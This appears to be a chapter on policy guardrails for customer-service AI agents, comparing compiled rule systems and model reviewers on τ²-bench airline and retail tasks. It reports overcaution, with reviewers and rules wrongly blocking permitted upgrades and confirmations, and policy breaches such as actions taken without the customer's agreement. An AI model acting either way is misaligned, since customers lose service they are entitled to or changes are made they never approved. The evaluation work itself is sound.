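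A widow who knows her late husband's password can log in to his account, but the password gives her no authority over his estate. Any power of attorney she held for him ended when he died. The company can check the death certificate, her identity and the court document naming the person who may deal with the estate. Code can then mark the account, stop outgoing payments and cancel birthday emails. Many banks release balances below a set limit without the court document, and code can apply that limit too.

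When someone reports that a customer has died, the agent can take the first report and explain which documents to send, without revealing the balance. It shouldn't close the account based only on a chat message, because the report may be mistaken or malicious. A staff member has to deal with the rest. For example, two of the customer's children may each claim to be in charge, or the funeral director may need paying before the court has issued any documents.

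**A verified customer following a fraudster's instructions.** The right person has logged in and asks for the payment herself, but a fraudster has talked her into it. PYMNTS calls this authorised push payment fraud. A stronger login doesn't prevent it, but does help when somebody else starts the payment, as happens in 71% of fraud incidents in PYMNTS's figures.

Careful people also fall for these scams. In Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams*, a finance professor explains that fraudsters create fear and urgency because stress pushes people to decide quickly, and pose as authorities because most people defer to authority. In 2025, Americans reported about $893 million in losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI, including $352 million lost by people over 60.

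A document check helps little here because the customer's papers are all in order. Code can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and hold a large first payment to a new payee for a few hours. Working out whether someone has coached the customer takes judgment. A model reviewer might flag a message such as "he told me not to discuss this with the bank" and pass the case to a staff member, who can ask open questions and suggest that the customer call her grandson on his usual number.

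Some honest payments also show those signs. For example, a customer buying a house hurriedly sends a large sum to a new payee on a solicitor's instructions. She may lose the house if staff hold the payment too long, but if they release a fraudulent payment, the customer and the bank are left to argue over reimbursement.

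## Turning a written refund policy into code

After identifying the customer, a company still has to decide whether its policy allows the request. Most refund and cancellation policies are prose written for staff, so someone has to translate them before code can apply them. The airline policy in τ²-bench is a convenient example because it has only 167 lines, several research groups have turned it into code, and its cancellation rule combines facts from the booking system with facts that only the customer can supply.

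### The cancellation rule as one expression

If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must refuse to cancel and transfer the case to a staff member. Otherwise a "flight can be cancelled if any of the following is true", in the wording that Yu, Kim and Choi reproduce in *NOMOS* (2026). Four conditions follow:

- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
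- The ticket is for business class.
- The customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

The agent must also list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it cancels anything. As one expression, this gives:

**may cancel = C and not F and (T or A or B or (I and R))**

The table defines each letter and shows the expression worked out for two invented bookings. Both examples assume that the insurance covers illness but not a change of plans.

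| | Input | Source | Booking 1 | Booking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Customer has agreed to this cancellation | Customer says | Yes | Yes |
| F | Customer has flown part of the trip | Recorded fact | No | No |
| T | Booked within the last 24 hours | Recorded fact | Yes (20 hours ago) | No (three weeks ago) |
| A | Airline cancelled the flight | Recorded fact | No | No |
| B | Business class | Recorded fact | No | No |
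| I | Has travel insurance | Recorded fact | No | Yes |
| R | Insurance covers the reason | Customer says | No ("my plans changed") | Yes ("I've got flu") |
| | **May cancel?** | | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Booking 1 qualifies because of when it was made, so the customer's reason makes no difference. Booking 2 fails the first three conditions and qualifies only through the insurance. The airline has a record of the insurance, but it knows about the flu only because the customer mentioned it. If she had said her plans had changed, the agent would have had to refuse her request, and she could then have opened a new chat and reported the flu. The expression has the same weakness as the kettle shop's refund check, which relied on a reason chosen by the model.

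The policy also requires the agent to ask for the reason, and "the airline cancelled" is one of the possible answers. Here the code should ignore the answer and read the flight's status.

### How much of the policy depends on the conversation

*PolicyGuard* splits the whole airline policy into 43 requirements and, counting by hand, finds that 29 of them depend on the dialogue or on the result of an earlier tool call. The other 14, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, can be checked using only the state-changing call itself. All five cancellation requirements are among the 29. A call to cancel_reservation contains a booking number, which isn't enough to determine whether the ticket is for business class.

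The figure of 29 is a little misleading, because it combines facts in the airline's database with facts that exist only in the chat. The appendix labels each requirement, so it is possible to separate them:

| Part of the policy | Call alone is enough | Also needs company records | Needs the conversation, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Changing a booking | 6 | 5 | 2 |
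| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **10** | **19** |

Code can look up records to check that a payment method is in the customer's profile, or that a change doesn't reduce the number of checked bags. With access to the database, hard-coded checks could cover 24 of the 43 requirements. Without the conversation, though, code can check only one of the five cancellation requirements, the rule about flights already flown.

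Some of the labels are debatable. The researchers classed "one tool call per turn" as a matter of dialogue, although a program can count the calls. They also classed the ban on compensating customers for unlisted reasons as checkable from the tool call, although the call is unlikely to show the real reason. *PolicyGuard* notes that reclassifying three borderline requirements would reduce the 29 to 26. The researchers had some interest in a high number, because their system is a model reviewer that reads the dialogue, but the conversation would still matter under any plausible relabelling.

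A check that receives only the agent's booking call, without the conversation, can't verify that the customer agreed, however well it is programmed. Suppose the agent makes two identical calls, one for a customer who said yes and one for a customer who never answered. The check receives the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of the customers.

*PolicyGuard* proves a general version of this using squared error. Each check gives a probability that the call complies, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 or 0). If half the customers behind identical calls agreed, the best prediction from the call alone is 0.5, with an error of 0.5² = 0.25 every time. A check that read and understood the conversation could have an error of zero. In general, the extra error from seeing only the call equals the average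 variance in the true probability of compliance among conversations that lead to the same call. The proof doesn't guarantee that a model given the conversation will understand it.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

A programmer could translate 167 lines by hand in a few days. For a company with hundreds of pages of policy that change every month, it would help if a model did the first draft. NOMOS, a system from the company Corners that an October 2026 preprint describes, uses a model in this way. The model works only during preparation, and ordinary code then applies the finished rules to each tool call. The preparation has four steps:

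1. Code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. A language model reads the clauses and proposes rules, each of which blocks certain tools under a certain condition. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Code checks every proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It keeps a rule only if a majority of the five samples agree on it.
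4. Code writes out the surviving rules with the policy sentence behind each one, along with a log of every repair and rejection.

In the second step, the model must pick each condition from a fixed list, and code uses the condition to determine the rule type. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some came out backwards, blocking the case the policy permitted.

The cancellation rule is easy to get wrong because the policy lists when the agent may cancel, while the code must specify when to block. The policy allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions is met, so the code should block only if none is. That means the customer booked more than 24 hours ago, *and* the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, *and* the ticket isn't for business class, *and* the customer either has no insurance or has a reason that it doesn't cover. If the code reverses each condition but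 keeps the policy's "or" between them, it will block booking 1 just because it isn't in business class.

NOMOS handles all of this with a single condition called cancellation_ineligible. The model matches it to the cancellation sentence and to the tool cancel_reservation, and a programmer writes the code that checks whether a booking is ineligible. The airline, retail and telecom policies have 34 such conditions in total. The model matches each one to a sentence and a tool, but people write the logic, so the compilation is only partly automatic.

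Corners has not released that code. For comparison, the researchers also wrote 16 airline rules by hand, which don't check whether the insurance covers the customer's reason, so booking 2 would go through whatever reason the customer gave.

Yu and colleagues distinguish rules that block a call *while* a condition holds from rules that block it *until* a condition holds. The two act differently when information is missing. A rule that blocks while a ticket is basic economy lets the call through if nobody has looked up the ticket, but a rule that blocks until the customer has agreed stops the call if there is no record of an agreement. NOMOS therefore favours the "until" form for confirmations and authorisations.

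NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. An agent's statement that "the customer has approved this" therefore has no effect, even if an attacker has tricked the agent into believing it.

The confirmation rule also shows that a programmer has to make many decisions the policy's author never considered. In NOMOS, each "yes" covers one attempt at a state-changing call. In one test, a customer agreed to a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried the same booking again. The code blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the "yes". The agent apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a staff member.

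Yu and colleagues defend this result because an agent that keeps retrying could depart from what the customer approved. But this customer had approved this exact booking, so it looks like a wrongful block. The agent could have avoided the transfer by asking again. The policy requires confirmation before the agent updates the database, but it doesn't explicitly require a new confirmation after a failed attempt. It also requires the agent to list the details before the customer agrees. The researchers left this requirement out of their hand-written rules because they don't think a machine can check it.

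### Rules that could never have worked

The model proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules across its five samples. In the third step, code found structural faults in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules. The faulty rules named real tools and looked reasonable but could not have worked as intended.

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
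| Demands the customer's confirmation for a simple lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool, with no valid way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **7** |

After the vote and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. Because the totals cover five samples of the same text, many of the 29 faults are probably the same mistake repeated. In a separate experiment that gives a better idea of the danger, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, including the vote, for a fresh batch of proposed rules. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

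The most striking fault came from the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that search by email address and by name, until the customer was authenticated. The agent needed one of those two tools to authenticate anyone, so it could not have helped any retail customer.

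A staff member reading the same sentence would know that the search comes first. NOMOS has to get this from a table of which tools can satisfy which conditions. Using the table, code detected that the rule blocked both search tools, and it removed them from the rule. But the code checks only one rule at a time, so if two rules each block the tool that the other needs, both pass. The researchers built a file with this fault, and it loaded without an error.

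A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposed rules read an argument that the tool didn't have. Another required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, although the airline has no authentication tool. That rule would have refused every call if a later check hadn't dropped it.

A rule can also pass every structural check and still be backwards. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The tool existed and the condition made sense, so the structural checks found nothing wrong.

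Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent that had worked without any rules. In conversations that the benchmark scored as successful, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Some of those 47 may have been improper, since a successful conversation can still contain an improper call, but a rule that refuses nearly all of the requests is clearly wrong. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, so the right fix was to remove it only from the payment tool.

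Replaying takes little effort, and a company that already has chat records with the matching tool calls should do it before switching on any new rule. But NOMOS flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. The airline confirmation rule refused five of six bookings, so it was not flagged. Most of its refusals happened because the agent had made several changes on a single "yes". A rule that wrongly turned away one customer in ten is probably more common than one that is completely backwards, but it would fall far below the threshold, so someone has to read the refusals to find it.

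### The same policy in Python and Datalog

IBM's ToolGuard generates ordinary Python instead of choosing from a list of conditions. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe how a model first assigns passages of the policy to tools. For each passage, it also invents some requests that comply and some that don't, and these become tests. A model then writes a guard function for each tool. If the function fails a test, the model tries again, until everything passes or it runs out of attempts. A guard for cancellations might look like this:

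```python
def check_cancellation(booking, now, agreed, reason_covered):
    if booking.any_flight_flown or not agreed:
        return "block"
    if (now - booking.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
            or booking.airline_cancelled
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or (booking.insured and reason_covered)):
        return "allow"
    return "block"
```

Python can express any calculation, such as $50 for each bag above an allowance that depends on the cabin and the customer's membership level. In NOMOS, a programmer would first have to add a condition for this. But a model that writes code freely has more ways to get it wrong. GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that applied to each tool, and its overall score for this task fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the end of the document. The best guards passed 82% of 61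 hand-written tests when the model started from a correct list of passages, and 75% when it started from a generated list. Current models would probably do better than these models from 2024 and 2025.

Zwerdling and colleagues worry more about missing passages than irrelevant ones, because an expert can delete an irrelevant passage at a glance but has to reread the policy to find a missing one. The generated tests don't catch missing passages, since the model writes no tests for a passage it has overlooked. If the model misreads a sentence, its tests may repeat the misreading, and a backwards rule about overdue bills could then pass all of them.

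In the function above, every value except `agreed` and `reason_covered` comes from the booking record or the clock. It is unclear whether ToolGuard could fill in those two. Zwerdling and colleagues write that their guards have access to the conversation history, but *PolicyGuard*, which ran ToolGuard as a comparison, reports that the generated guards don't receive it. The guards can look up company records, since *PolicyGuard* also counted 7 to 10 extra lookups by them per simulated task. Even with the whole conversation, the Python code would have to determine whether "I've got flu" is a covered reason. It would need either a list of words to search for or a call to a language model, and a guard that calls a model is no longer purely hard-coded.

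FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses Datalog, a database language made of if-then rules. The system records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before a state-changing call runs, code applies the rules to this history. A simplified version of the cancellation policy, leaving out the flown-flight and confirmation rules, would be:

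```
Deny(call)   :- Cancels(call, b), Retrieved(b), not MayCancel(b).
MayCancel(b) :- BookedWithin24Hours(b).
MayCancel(b) :- AirlineCancelled(b).
MayCancel(b) :- BusinessClass(b).
MayCancel(b) :- Insured(b), ReasonCovered(b).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The four lines for MayCancel give four separate ways to qualify, so together they work as an "or".

The event history is most useful for checking what happened earlier and in what order. A rule can require that an approval came before the call and in the same session. The retail rules use the history to track an order's original payment method through a series of lookups and changes. Unlike some Python programs, Datalog rules over a finite set of facts always produce an answer. A company can also search the rules for contradictions before using them.

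Datalog cannot interpret a sentence on its own, so FORGE lets rules call outside functions, for example to process text. Some of the airline rules need this. One blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags. Another blocks an ineligible cancellation, but only if code has classified the customer's stated reason as a user error.

*PolicyGuard* criticises how PCAS, an earlier version of FORGE, handled such conditions. The published airline policy searched the messages for words on a hand-made list, which fails when a customer phrases things differently. A customer who writes "I'm bringing my skis" wants to check something in but hasn't used the word "bag", so the code may wrongly block the booking. The cancellation rule can wrongly allow a cancellation. "I put June instead of July" describes a user error without the words "error", "mistake" or "wrong", and if the code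 doesn't recognise it, the cancellation goes through unless another rule blocks it.

A longer word list would catch more phrasings but also more false matches, such as "there's no mistake, I just don't want to go". Palumbo and colleagues now say that a policy's author can instead connect a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. A classifier should handle paraphrases better, but the formal rule's verdict then depends on a model's interpretation.

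Companies can also buy or download much of the software for this. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that before language model agents, specialists coded business rules by hand into products such as IBM Watson Assistant, Microsoft Power Automate and Google Dialogflow. For permissions, companies can use policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar and Open Policy Agent's Rego. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the engines that run these languages base decisions mainly on who is asking, which groups they belong to and the attributes of what they want to use. The company can supply the booking time and cabin as attributes, but another program has to interpret the chat and record the customer's "yes" and her reason for cancelling before the engine can use them. Yu and colleagues mention a project that translates agents' instructions into Cedar and uses Cedar's analyser to look for rules that conflict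 or have no effect.

### Missing clauses and rules that go too far

NOMOS proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Some sentences, such as the ban on giving customers subjective recommendations, could not have become rules about tool calls. Others should have, such as the retail policy's restriction on which payment method can receive a refund. This restriction is well suited to code because the order record contains the original payment method. But the compiled rules don't cover it, and in one test conversation the agent issued a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. Nothing warns the company when a check like this is missing.

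A policy sentence can also be turned into a rule that misses the sentence's purpose. The retail policy stresses that the agent must collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call, because the shop allows only one modification per order and a customer who forgets an item can't add it later. NOMOS compiled this reminder into a check for mismatched item counts. The counts can match even if the agent never asks whether the customer wants to change anything else, and she can still lose the chance to do so.

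Other rules block actions that the policy allows. NOMOS turned the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool update_reservation_flights for every basic economy booking. But the agent also uses that tool to change cabins, which the policy allows for any customer whose flights stay the same. The rule therefore prevents basic economy customers from paying for an upgrade.

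Yu and colleagues examined 15 refusals under this rule, all of attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of the refusals were wrong. The other 11 may have been justified for reasons the rule doesn't check, such as how the agent had presented the price. The 16 hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. People who translate a policy one sentence at a time can evidently make this mistake as easily as a model can.

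Translating a policy can also introduce wrong numbers. *PolicyGuard* has a model write a checklist for each tool. When the researchers compared the checklists with the original policy by hand, they found 34 of the 43 requirements in full, 8 in part and 1 missing. The checklists also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. The model that reviews the agent's actions may notice this error because it reads the policy alongside the checklist. Compiled code would apply the wrong number every time and charge these customers $50 for a fourth bag that should be free. Structural checks would not catch the error, since three is as valid a number as four.

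Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking a translation in both directions, to confirm that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. This would catch the missing refund rule and probably the baggage error. It could easily miss the error in the basic economy rule, which matches a sentence in the policy word for word, because the exception is in a different paragraph. Test cases are better at finding this kind of fault, if they include requests the policy allows as well as ones it forbids. Here, one request to upgrade a basic economy ticket would have revealed the error.

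## Hard-coded checks and model reviewers compared on the same tasks

Hard-coded checks and model reviewers both make mistakes, so a company choosing between them needs to know how often each blocks forbidden actions and how often it blocks permitted ones. Several research groups have measured this on τ²-bench by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a check.

### How τ²-bench scores an agent

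In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund for a cancelled flight, and the agent has to respond using the company's policy and tools. The attempt passes only if, when the conversation ends, the database is in the correct state and what the agent told the customer meets any requirements for the task. *PolicyGuard* classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests the agent should refuse and 26 as requests it should carry out.

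The usual measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Researchers estimate pass^k for each task from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Its pass^4 is 0 because one of the four attempts failed.

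Attempts are seldom independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 passed 64% of attempts at the airline tasks. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been about 17%, but it was 46%. The agent handled many tasks correctly every time and failed others repeatedly.

A real customer usually makes a request once, so pass^1 is the better guide to how many customers get the right result. A high pass^4 means customers with the same request get the right result consistently. A check can raise pass^4 while lowering pass^1 by making an agent fail the same tasks every time instead of occasionally.

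Scores vary a lot with the model and the test set-up. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their tests because the best score on the public leaderboard was already above 98%. But in *PolicyGuard*'s set-up, GPT 5.4 had a telecom pass^4 of 19%. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 99.1% of the telecom tasks at least once in three attempts but only 74.6% all three times.

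The scorer also misses some policy violations. An agent that makes the correct change without first getting the customer's agreement can still pass, because the final database is right. Yu and colleagues found at least one violation in 52 of the 239 retail attempts that an unguarded agent passed.

### Code against a model reviewer on 50 airline tasks

The most direct comparison comes from *PolicyGuard* (June 2026), which ran three agents through the airline tasks four times each. One set of runs had no guard, and another used the Python checks that IBM's ToolGuard had generated from the policy. In the main version of the third set-up, a model reviewer read the conversation, the policy and a checklist before each state-changing call. The reviewer was always the same model as the agent, so a weak agent never had a stronger model checking its calls.

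The table counts the tasks that each agent passed in all four attempts.

| Agent | Protection | Refusals, of 24 | Permitted actions, of 26 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 0.46 |
| | ToolGuard's code | 21 | 5 | 0.52 |
| | Model reviewer | 24 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 0.72 |
| | ToolGuard's code | 24 | 5 | 0.58 |
| | Model reviewer | 24 | 15 | 0.78 |
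| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 0.48 |
| | ToolGuard's code | 19 | 3 | 0.44 |
| | Model reviewer | 24 | 6 | 0.60 |

ToolGuard's code helped all three agents refuse forbidden requests, but it also stopped them from doing some permitted work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused correctly in 23 of 24 tasks without the code, so the code could add only one success there, and it reduced successes on permitted actions by eight. When an agent is stronger, any check has fewer mistakes to catch but just as many chances to block a permitted action.

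With Sonnet, ToolGuard blocked 79% of attempted state-changing calls. Only 59 went through in 200 conversations, compared with 168 without a guard. Some blocks were correct even in tasks that called for an action, because an agent may try to make a booking before the customer has agreed. But ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, and agents often retried blindly. The model reviewer named the missing step, and the agent could usually fix the problem in one turn.

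The retries added to the cost. The 200 conversations with Sonnet cost $47 without a guard, $50 with the model reviewer and $59 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's own checks need no model call, but that saving can disappear if the agent spends several more turns retrying after a check blocks it.

ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.52, an apparent exception, but lowered its success on single attempts from 64% to 57.5%. The code made the agent more consistent, partly by making it fail the same tasks every time.

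These results may understate what ToolGuard can do, because *PolicyGuard* ran the tool's checks without the conversation history, which ToolGuard's developers say the checks can use. The test therefore shows the harm done by code that has no record of whether a customer agreed. Code with access to the conversation might block less.

### How certain the differences are

Fifty tasks is a small sample, and each task moves the score by two percentage points. With GPT 5.4, the reviewer's gain of 12 points over no guard has a 95% interval from 2 to 24 points. With Gemini, the interval for the same comparison runs from 0 to 26. The reviewer's 6-point lead over ToolGuard with GPT 5.4 could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −4 to +16. *PolicyGuard* gives no intervals for ToolGuard against no guard, so ToolGuard's gain of three tasks with GPT 5.4 and loss of two tasks with Gemini are weak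 evidence that it helps or hurts.

The evidence that the reviewer helps is stronger when the three agents' results are combined. The reviewer turned 20 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures. The researchers' test statistic is (20 − 5) / √25 = 3, and a result this extreme would occur about three times in a thousand if the reviewer made no difference. However, the three agents faced the same 50 tasks, so the cases are not fully independent. Nearly all of the net improvement came from refusals, where the reviewer gained 13 tasks and lost none. On permitted actions, it gained 7 and lost 5.

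The reviewer made much less difference in the other two domains. With GPT 5.4, the number of tasks passed in all four attempts rose from 68 to 69 of 114 in retail and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom, changes too small to call an improvement.

The checklist also seems to matter. When the reviewer had only the policy and the conversation, each agent passed just one more airline task than it did without a guard. GPT 5.4's pass^4 rose to 0.50 when it reviewed its own proposed actions with the same policy and checklist, and to 0.58 with the separate reviewer. That test covered only one model, but it suggests that a second call with a narrower task helps more than asking the agent to review its own actions.

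### The reviewer's own mistakes

The model reviewer also wrongly blocked some actions. In one airline task, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini reviewer rejected this because it wasn't the literal word "yes". The agent passed that task in one of four attempts with the reviewer and in all four without it. In another task, the customer had already declined travel insurance, but the reviewer required the agent to offer it again with the cost and benefits. A model can apply a policy as literally as a keyword check does, even though a company might choose a model reviewer because it should understand paraphrases.

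The reviewer also approved calls that it should have stopped. It accepted the Sonnet agent's claim that a gift card held enough money to cover a fare difference, and the Gemini agent's claim that a flight was available on the requested date. Both claims were wrong, and the airline's booking system rejected both calls. Code can compare a balance with a price, so there is little reason to leave that check to a reviewer.

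Reviewing also added an average of 13 seconds to a conversation with GPT 5.4, 19 seconds with Sonnet and 45 seconds with Gemini. The extra cost was about 0.7 to 1.6 cents per conversation. When the smaller GPT 5.4-mini reviewed GPT 5.4, conversations took almost no longer than without a guard, but pass^4 fell from 0.58 to 0.52, the same as with ToolGuard.

### What a check loses without the conversation

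A check that sees only the tool call does worst when half the customers agreed, with an expected squared error of 0.25. The error is smaller with a more careful agent. If 90% of the customers agreed, the best prediction is 0.9, and the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A real check, however, has to allow or block and can't output 0.9, so it must either let through the 10% of customers who never agreed or turn away the 90% who did.

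*PolicyGuard* tested this by hiding the messages between the customer and the agent from a model reviewer that worked without a checklist. The reviewer could still see the policy and the record of tool calls and their results. With the messages, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 26% of its 104 attempts at permitted actions. Without them, it succeeded in none, because the reviewer blocked every state-changing call. As expected with those calls blocked, success on the refusal tasks rose slightly, from 96% to 99%.

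The 26% success rate was already poor, since GPT 5.4 succeeded in 43% of the same attempts with no guard in *PolicyGuide*. Still, the reviewer used the same model and policy in both runs, so the drop from 26% to zero comes from the missing messages. A more trusting reviewer would probably have made the opposite mistake and allowed actions that no customer had approved.

The result applies to code as much as to models. But code can work without interpreting a whole conversation if another part of the system records the facts it needs, such as whether the customer has said "yes" since the last change.

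### NOMOS and the number of broken rules

NOMOS works this way, so its rules can require the customer's confirmation. Yu and colleagues tested it with a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, which attempted each airline task five times and each retail task four times. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because scoring NOMOS with its own rules would have been circular.

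| | Airline, no guard | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no guard | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a scored clause | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Share that broke a scored clause | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

Airline violations fell sharply, but the agent also made only a third as many changes. NOMOS refused 226 attempts. Retail is a clearer test because the agent stayed almost as active, yet its violations fell from 188 to 40. Retail success dropped slightly, which could be due to chance.

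The success rate on airline tasks went up, and chance would not easily explain the gain in pass^4. The higher rate may not mean that more customers got the changes they were entitled to, because 24 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal. An agent that never changed anything could pass up to 48% of attempts.

With NOMOS, a second agent, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 46.8% of its 250 airline attempts, up from 22.8%, but it made only 28 state-changing calls in total. At least 89 of its 117 successes therefore involved no change to the database. NOMOS made the agent much safer, but left it of little use to customers who wanted to change a flight.

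The violation rates depend on how one reads the confirmation clause. Yu and colleagues' main count requires a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rate without a guardrail falls to 36.8% on airline tasks and 13.6% on retail tasks. The rates with NOMOS are still much lower, at 2.6% and 5.3%.

The scoring also covers only the clauses the researchers wrote as rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given the full policy and flagged 14 further calls in a sample of 160, for reasons such as a changed destination or a price the agent hadn't recalculated. The 2.6% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent broke the airline's policy as a whole.

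Claude was not a reliable judge either. It disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 of the sampled calls when it saw only the clauses those rules covered. The researchers checked these cases against the transcripts and found that Claude had the facts wrong in 30 of them. It judged four bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule, although the customers had made them 23 hours earlier. Another 43 disagreements were about what should count as a confirmation, which checking the transcripts cannot settle. In three cases, the hand-written rules had missed a real violation.

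This is fairly good evidence for dividing the work between hard-coded checks and model reviewers. Hard-coded checks should handle dates, because the model got a 23-hour period wrong. But a rule can't decide what the airline meant by "explicit" agreement until someone has chosen a definition.

NOMOS is also much faster than a model reviewer, because its checks take microseconds and need no model call. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard's reviewer, it added 74% to the average running time of a conversation. The increase calculated from PolicyGuard's own figures is 40% to 66%, depending on the model.

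### FORGE on the full airline and retail sets

An early version of FORGE, which checks each call against Datalog rules and a history of events, raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks. Palumbo and colleagues later ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each and found smaller gains.

| Agent | Airline pass^4, no guard | Airline pass^4, FORGE | Retail pass^4, no guard | Retail pass^4, FORGE |
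|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the airline improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three models without a guard, passed four fewer airline tasks with FORGE than without it. That drop could be chance, but the pattern was similar for Sonnet, the strongest agent tested with ToolGuard, which gained the least from the code and lost the most.

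In most combinations of agent and task, FORGE blocked nothing. It blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 airline combinations, and pass^4 rose by 45.5 percentage points in those 33. In retail, it blocked at least one call in 72 of 342 combinations, and pass^4 rose by 18.1 points in those 72. Evidently, blocked agents could often recover and finish the task properly, probably helped by FORGE's feedback about the rule they broke.

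A typical rule check took less than a thousandth of a second, and the rules increased running time by less than 7% and model costs by less than 4%.

FORGE and NOMOS both show that hard-coded checks can do better than ToolGuard did in *PolicyGuard*'s test, but not whether code or a model reviewer is better overall. FORGE's customer service tests compare it only with unguarded agents. GPT-5.2's 62% with FORGE can't be compared directly with GPT 5.4's 58% with a model reviewer, because the agents use different models and so do the simulated customers (Claude Opus 4.5 in FORGE's tests and GPT 4.1 in *PolicyGuard*'s).

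### Code for the facts, a reviewer for the questions

The obvious next step is to give each kind of check the work it does best. *Think Before You Act* describes a decision gate called JevAct, which does this in four steps:

1. Before any customer arrives, a language model turns the policy into yes/no questions, code that works out facts from company records, and a rule that combines the answers to the questions.
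2. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the code checks matters such as dates, amounts and the number of bags.
3. A second model, Kev-27B, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this cancellation. It doesn't write any text but gives a probability for each possible answer. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
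4. If the code finds a violation or the answers break the rule, JevAct discards the call and tells the agent what went wrong.

The agent can revise a state-changing call twice. After that, JevAct lets the next proposal through without checking it, so that a faulty check can't block the customer forever. JevAct can therefore improve an agent's work, but it is a weak barrier against an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden. A company that uses this design for refunds would also need a firm limit that still applies when JevAct stops checking.

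The researchers ran parts of the gate separately on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt at each task.

| Check on state-changing calls | pass^1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Questions for the decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Send every call back once without checking it | 50.0% |

Code produced most of the improvement. The difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks, so it is unclear whether the questions added anything once the code was in place. Sending every call back had no effect on GPT-4.1 but helped gpt-oss-120b. The share of tasks that gpt-oss-120b completed in all three attempts rose from 32% to 42%, both with the full gate and when the program sent calls back without checking them. For some agents, much of the benefit may come from getting a second chance, regardless of the reviewer's verdict.

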